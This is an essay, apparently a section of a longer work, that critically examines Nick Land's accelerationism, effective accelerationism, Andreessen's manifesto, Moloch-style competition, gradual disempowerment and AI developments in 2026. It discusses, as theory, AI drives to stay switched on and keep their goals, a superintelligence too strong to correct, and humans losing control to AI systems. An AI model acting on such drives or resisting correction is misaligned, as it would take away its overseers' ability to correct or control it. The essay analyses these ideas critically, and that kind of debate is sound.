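Many AI safety researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, if capital, or the machines it funds, became an intelligent agent, it could aim to make paperclips however intelligent it was, or to promote human welfare if its designers managed to give it that goal. Land rejects the thesis for reasons he gives in his blog post "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*.

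Land starts from the basic AI drives, aims that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro thinks would serve almost any goal. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to cure malaria would both need to stay switched on, obtain resources and use them efficiently. Land then makes the much bolder claim that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that in nature, something comes to be valued for its own sake only when a means to another end grows out of proportion. Sexual desire, for example, evolved because it led to offspring, but people who use contraception still feel it.

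The example doesn't really support his conclusion. It shows that a means can turn into an end, but the new end needn't be surviving or acquiring resources. People also love music, friends and useless knowledge for their own sake, whatever the evolutionary reasons. Pollack accepts that Land may be right that there is no higher purpose outside nature, but replies that he would then be free to choose any goal he liked, such as loving his neighbour, and needn't choose the growth of intelligence.

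A more basic problem is that useful means are not final ends. The paperclip machine collects steel because steel makes paperclips, and it would stop if more steel no longer helped. Land's summary also omits one of the drives on Omohundro's list, which is that an agent will usually try to preserve its existing goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting them. Land uses the basic drives to argue that other goals disappear, but this drive protects them.

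Land has a better argument, which is based on competition. If one machine economy grows by 5 per cent a year, and another of the same initial size grows by 4 per cent because it spends some of its output on human happiness, the first will be 2.6 times larger after a century and about 120 times larger after five. But an agent could grow as fast as possible now and postpone spending on its other goals. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, points out that a friendly AI and a paperclip-making AI would agree on most practical matters for a very long time. Both would want energy, computers and space probes, and they would differ mainly over what to do with them in the distant future. Competition might therefore make them behave alike even though their goals differ.

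### Gandhi and the pill

AI safety writers often illustrate goal preservation with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses because he doesn't want people to die. In a post called "Will-to-Think", Land imagines a different pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he can't predict, since only someone who had taken the pill could follow the reasoning.

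Land thinks Gandhi can only take the pill or refuse it, and that refusing would place his present values above thought. Land considers refusal self-defeating because Gandhi would have to think to defend his values, and because people who refuse to think will lose in the long run to those who are willing to.

As some of Land's readers have objected, Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what it would mean to keep or improve his values. Land could answer that working this out also requires thinking, which might itself change Gandhi's values. That is probably true, but it matters how they change. If Gandhi reads an argument and gives up a belief because it was mistaken, he has learned something, but if the pill makes him cruel as a side effect, he hasn't discovered that cruelty is good, however intelligent he has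 become. Land doesn't distinguish between these cases, so his story gives no reason to trust the values Gandhi ends up with.

Taylor takes a position between Land's and the orthogonality thesis, and calls it the obliqueness thesis. She agrees with Land that intelligence and goals are not independent. A rabbit can't have a preference about how to turn stars into computers, because it can't represent the question. Keeping preferences consistent also takes a lot of thought. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three pennies less. This loop is easy to spot, but checking a whole system of preferences for loops is hard, so more intelligent agents will tend to have more consistent goals.

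But many different sets of goals are internally consistent, and Taylor sees no reason why greater intelligence should select only one of them. This seems the most defensible of the three positions. It should worry anyone who hopes to fix human values permanently in a machine, because those values may change a good deal as the machine learns, but it doesn't support Land's expectation that they will vanish. Taylor suggests that people might influence the far future through an early choice that later development never entirely removes, as happened with the QWERTY keyboard layout.

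### Reasons and wants

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, who like Land contributed to the 2014 anthology, criticized Land on different grounds in Triple Ampersand (2025). He argues that Land's position is shielded from reasons, and that the dispute with Land is therefore about what counts as philosophy. Negarestani considers philosophy a task, and thinks people who treat it as a set of positions to choose from have misunderstood it.

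"Teleoplexy" contains good evidence for Negarestani's charge. Land treats criticism of modernity as one more stabilising mechanism, like a thermostat, which lets him classify an objection without answering it. He also says that only the emerging intelligence could fully understand itself. If so, it is hard to see how he knows so much about it. But he also says that accelerationism can advance only by tracking the predicted development, "whether to confirm or disconfirm" it. This counts against Negarestani because it invites people to test the theory, even though Land doesn't say what result would disconfirm it.

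An older objection is that capital still depends on human wants. A factory that makes shoes nobody will buy soon closes. Land answers in "Machinic Desire" that capital spreads like an addiction and reprograms the desires of the people it spreads through. Carissimo and Korecki make a more modest version of this point. In a financial bubble, people want an asset because its price is rising, and the price rises because they want it, so we can't assume their wants existed before the market. But capital still depends on human wants even if it shapes them.

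Land would do better to argue that the customers needn't be human. In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann described an economy that grows as fast as possible by putting everything back into production. Workers receive only what they need to keep working, so their food is an input, much like fuel. The model doesn't require a consumer who enjoys the results, and machines could replace the workers. An economy might move in this direction because, as Lê points out, competition compels producers to reinvest most of their profits.

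Actual economies are far from von Neumann's. Household spending accounts for about two-thirds of the American economy. In China it accounts for only around 40 per cent, and investment is about as large. That is much closer to production for its own sake, but China got there partly because its government spent decades favouring investment over consumption.

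## What have effective accelerationists and AI researchers made of it?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement for fast, unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos introduced e/acc in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name is partly a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could kill everyone.

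In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders of effective accelerationism, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), start from physics. They draw on Jeremy England, a physicist who thinks that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They see life as one such arrangement and intelligence as a quicker way for life to find energy. They describe firms and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many intelligent agents, and call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it moves resources to the meta-organisms most useful to civilization. A note credits Land with the same idea in his "original founding text for accelerationism". This is unlikely to be the 2017 essay, which came late and never quite makes the claim; "Machinic Desire" fits much better.

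The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm a16z, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and spells out how falling prices free up money for new products, steps that Land leaves out of his loop.

### Host or master?

Land calls mankind the "temporary host" of this process, "not its master". Andreessen takes the opposite view: "The techno-capital machine works for us." He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to everyone else. Andreessen also thinks comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good the machines become. This is David Ricardo's principle that two partners can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing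 everything.

Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for £1, and there are plenty of machines, no employer will pay that person much more than £1 an hour. They can still sell their labour, but they can't live on the wage. Nordhaus's figure is better evidence, but it describes a period when industry needed people as workers. In Land's account, people can also do well for as long as the process needs them, so three centuries of rising living standards fit his account as well as Andreessen's. The two disagree about what happens once machines can replace people, and evidence from before that point can't show who is right.

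In *The no-human future*, Lê argues that the technologists misunderstand accelerationism. They expect technology to lift humanity towards something like paradise, whereas Land began with an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". In a later passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), Lê says that Land's ideas have reached technology culture in "distorted and partial forms", and that humans can contribute to Land's future only by getting out of the way.

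This is a fair description of Andreessen, who wants 50 billion people on Earth and more on other planets. It fits the founders less well. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular loyalty to biological life, and Jezos calls himself a post-humanist. They expect intelligence to spread to the stars by moving to other materials. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concludes that anyone who takes artificial general intelligence seriously should read e/acc as a plan to speed up humanity's replacement, a reading that fits the founders. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses the movement as a rebranding of neoliberal market optimism, which fits Andreessen.

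Land might not object to having his ideas inverted. In conversation with Lê, he discusses some American communists who want to accelerate capitalism because they expect it to abolish work. He doubts that it will lead where they think, but if they recommend acceleration, he says, "then I'm your brother". Andreessen also recommends acceleration, so by that standard he is Land's ally too.

### A purpose and a programme

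The process Land describes has no goal beyond its own growth. The founders of e/acc give it a direction, which they call the "will of the universe", and urge people to follow it. But even if physics makes some futures more likely, that doesn't make them good. A reader commenting under their post imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nitrogen and phosphorus will nourish younger living things, which may be true but doesn't justify letting her die.

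Jezos and bayeslord also insist that an intelligence without consciousness is nothing to fear, because conscious forms would outcompete it. They give no evidence for this claim, which matters because if it is false, their growing civilization could end up containing nobody who experiences anything.

Their case against regulation is more substantial. They argue that regulators see only part of a complex, shifting system and use simple models of it, so accurate control is "practically impossible". They add that regulation makes firms more alike, and cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection improves a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more. Suppose half of an economy's firms grow by 10 per cent a year and the other half by 30 per cent. If the halves start out equal, the economy grows by 20 per cent in the first year and 20.8 per cent in the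 second, because the faster firms now make up more of it. If all firms grew by 20 per cent, growth would stay at 20 per cent. But fitness here means only growth, so the arithmetic would be the same if the faster firms got ahead by dumping waste in a river.

The argument also shows only that governments will steer badly. Both texts treat governments as capable of slowing technology down, which is why their authors object so strongly. Andreessen complains that America never built the thousand nuclear power stations Richard Nixon wanted by 2000, and adds that "we can now, anytime we decide we want to". Land would be unlikely to write that. Andreessen defines accelerationism as "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, so he treats it as something people choose to do. Land now separates speed from improvement altogether. In *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*,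 Sobchak quotes him as saying that the acceleration "isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached".

### How much influence has Land had?

Andreessen has called Land his "favorite philosopher", according to the New Yorker profile *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. Andreessen's manifesto lists Land as a "patron saint", along with more than fifty others, including Adam Smith, Andy Warhol and the Ayn Rand character John Galt. Mother Jones' *merchants of death* (2024) traces e/acc to Land but reports that its proponents distance themselves from him. That may be true of some, but not of Andreessen or the founders' note.

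In October 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson's audience that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". The same month, staff at Andreessen's firm discussed Land on its podcast. *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) also covered home batteries and the electricity grid. The episode's subtitle, "Who Is Nick Land?", suggests that many listeners didn't know who he was.

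The New Yorker reported in early 2026 that about a hundred people had come to a San Francisco mansion to hear Land. David Holz, founder of the image-generating company Midjourney, hosted the event, and Wolf Tivy, a founder of Palladium, organised it. Afterwards a group of mostly young people followed Land to a fire pit, and many said they worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney. The musician Grimes asked whether machines could serve human ends or would eat the universe. Land replied that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". He told her that the feedback loop between commerce and technology is the true engine of history, which is the central claim of his 2017 essay.

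This shows that people who build AI find Land interesting, but not that any of them built something differently because of him. The profile's author noticed how unsure they seemed about the world they were building. AI companies also have obvious commercial reasons to hurry.

There is even less evidence for the influence of the 2017 essay itself. Both "techno-capital" and the line that guests kept repeating at the party, "Nothing human makes it out of the near future", go back to "Meltdown". The a16z podcast introduces Land as a philosopher of the Dark Enlightenment, the subject of his 2012 essay. The New Atlantis dates the popularity of accelerationism to around 2017, when the essay appeared, but the unconditional accelerationists were also active that year. The essay is short and free online, so it may well have introduced many readers to Land, but nobody has shown that it did.

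When Compact asked Land about his influence on the technology industry, he said he had "no idea" and wasn't in regular contact with anyone there. In his view, these ideas are "coming back to us" from the future rather than spreading from him to Silicon Valley. This lets him treat both influence and the lack of it as confirmation.

### Land's record as a forecaster

Land told the Guardian in 1995 that "a really big upheaval is coming in 1996", when computers, broadcasting and telecommunications would converge. They did converge, but over the following two decades, and no such upheaval came in 1996. Compact reports that the CCRU then placed similar hopes in the Y2K computer bug. Instead, the dotcom boom collapsed and, later, Facebook arrived. Land had expected networks to dissolve individual identity, and was dismayed when people went online under their own names.

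Land regards today's AI as a vindication. In "Meltdown" he had favoured neural networks, which learn from examples, over programs that follow rules written by experts. He told Compact that nobody knows what is going on inside a large language model, because "You train it, rather than being able to program it." Land deserves some credit, since neural networks had many doubters in 1994, though plenty of researchers also backed them. But their success is weak evidence for his wider belief that power was draining away from the centre. A few large companies own the best networks and choose the data and rewards that shape them, even though a neural network has no central controller.

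In 2013 Land had written that "Our cause is depoliticization" and put his hopes in escaping democratic states, so he was surprised when a coalition much like the one he belonged to came close to power by winning an election. He told Compact that this "isn't the near future that I was seeing" and that he couldn't claim any "prophetic vindication". This matters for his theory because he had regarded democracy as a brake, and in 2024 American voters helped to release it. He was also far less certain at the San Francisco event than he had been in "Meltdown". He agreed with Yarvin that nobody knows where things are going, and said that "muddling through" describes the present world.

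In his latest statements, Land leaves people a little room to act. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he told Sobchak. Moving with a process can still include steering away from its dangers, as a canoeist without control of the river can paddle around rocks.

### Moloch and the fish farms

Some writers who want to prevent Land's future describe competition much as he does. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* in 2014, three years before Land's essay. He uses Moloch, a god who demands child sacrifice, as a metaphor for competition that forces people to give up whatever they value. Alexander knew Land's blog and discusses "Gnon", Land's name for nature as a god who punishes anyone who ignores its laws.

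In Alexander's best example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each one's waste costs every farm $1, so nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, they all earn $700. But an owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra waste. Every other owner has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, their earnings fall back to zero.

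A rule that binds every farm would solve this, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. Alexander accepts that such rules can help, but he doubts they can hold forever, because governments compete too. He thinks the lasting solution is a superintelligence with human values that is powerful enough to end the competition. Land, who rejects the orthogonality thesis, wouldn't expect it to keep those values. A more practical worry is that nobody would be strong enough to correct it if its designers got the values slightly wrong. So Alexander's remedy requires far more confidence in the designers than a treaty does.

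### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Institutions serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one funded by their taxes, and AI could put every government in that position. If machines do the work and generate the state's revenue, people may keep their votes but lose much of the bargaining power behind them. Companies that automate could then use their profits to lobby for rules that favour more automation, so that people's economic and political losses reinforce each other.

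This resembles Land's picture of a process that outgrows its host, but the argument neither develops his work nor depends on his theory of capital. It also gives a clearer reason why humans might lose control. As remedies, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, taxing the income that AI generates, keeping humans in important decisions, and using AI to help citizens follow and shape policy. They concede that nobody has a convincing plan yet. Several of these measures would put companies or countries that adopted them alone at a disadvantage, which is the same problem the fish farms faced.

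### Is the future already written?

Mechanize, a company whose founders want to automate all work, argues for inevitability on different grounds. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), its founders compare humanity to a stream running down a valley. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that societies in the Americas and Eurasia developed farming, cities and writing without contact. They infer that nature largely fixes the order in which people discover technologies. They think machines that replace workers will be so useful that somebody will build them, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

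The history is good evidence that few inventions depend on one inventor, but much weaker evidence about what people do with inventions. France and Germany had the same physics available, yet France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Mechanize sells environments for training AI agents, so it benefits if its customers believe that automation can't be stopped. Its founders also leave the timing open. Timing is most of the problem for Land, because a ten-year delay could give institutions the time he says they no longer have.

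### Acceleration and restraint in 2026

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published the best measurement so far of a loop like Land's. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Better models therefore help produce better models sooner, which is positive feedback in the engineering sense.

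If that pace lasts, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after what would once have been four years of progress. This supports Land's worry about shrinking time for decisions, but it doesn't yet show runaway acceleration. Suppose AI's help doubles the speed of research, and the better models that result add half the original speed, then a quarter, then an eighth. Research would keep getting faster but never exceed three times its original speed. For a runaway, each round would have to add at least as much speed as the one before, and we can't tell from a single doubling whether it does. The loop METR measured is also narrower than Land's, because it covers research at one company rather than commerce and industry as a whole.

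Attempts to restrain AI have so far led mostly to proposals. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before going further, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). The companies haven't agreed on any such limit, or even on how to measure capability. OpenAI suggested measuring it by how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (December 2026) offered to collaborate but objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

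The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security got further, since six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November. But the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, and a company that did could keep its commitments without slowing down.

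The clearest case of restraint in practice came on 5 December. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies (December 2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. Two fierce competitors gave up the prestige of publishing a major result before any attack had forced them to. But they held back only publication and announced no pause in research, although Digg (December 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked for one. Since two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third may find them too, so withholding the details mainly allows time to replace the vulnerable systems. Both companies have brought forward their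 own switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027.
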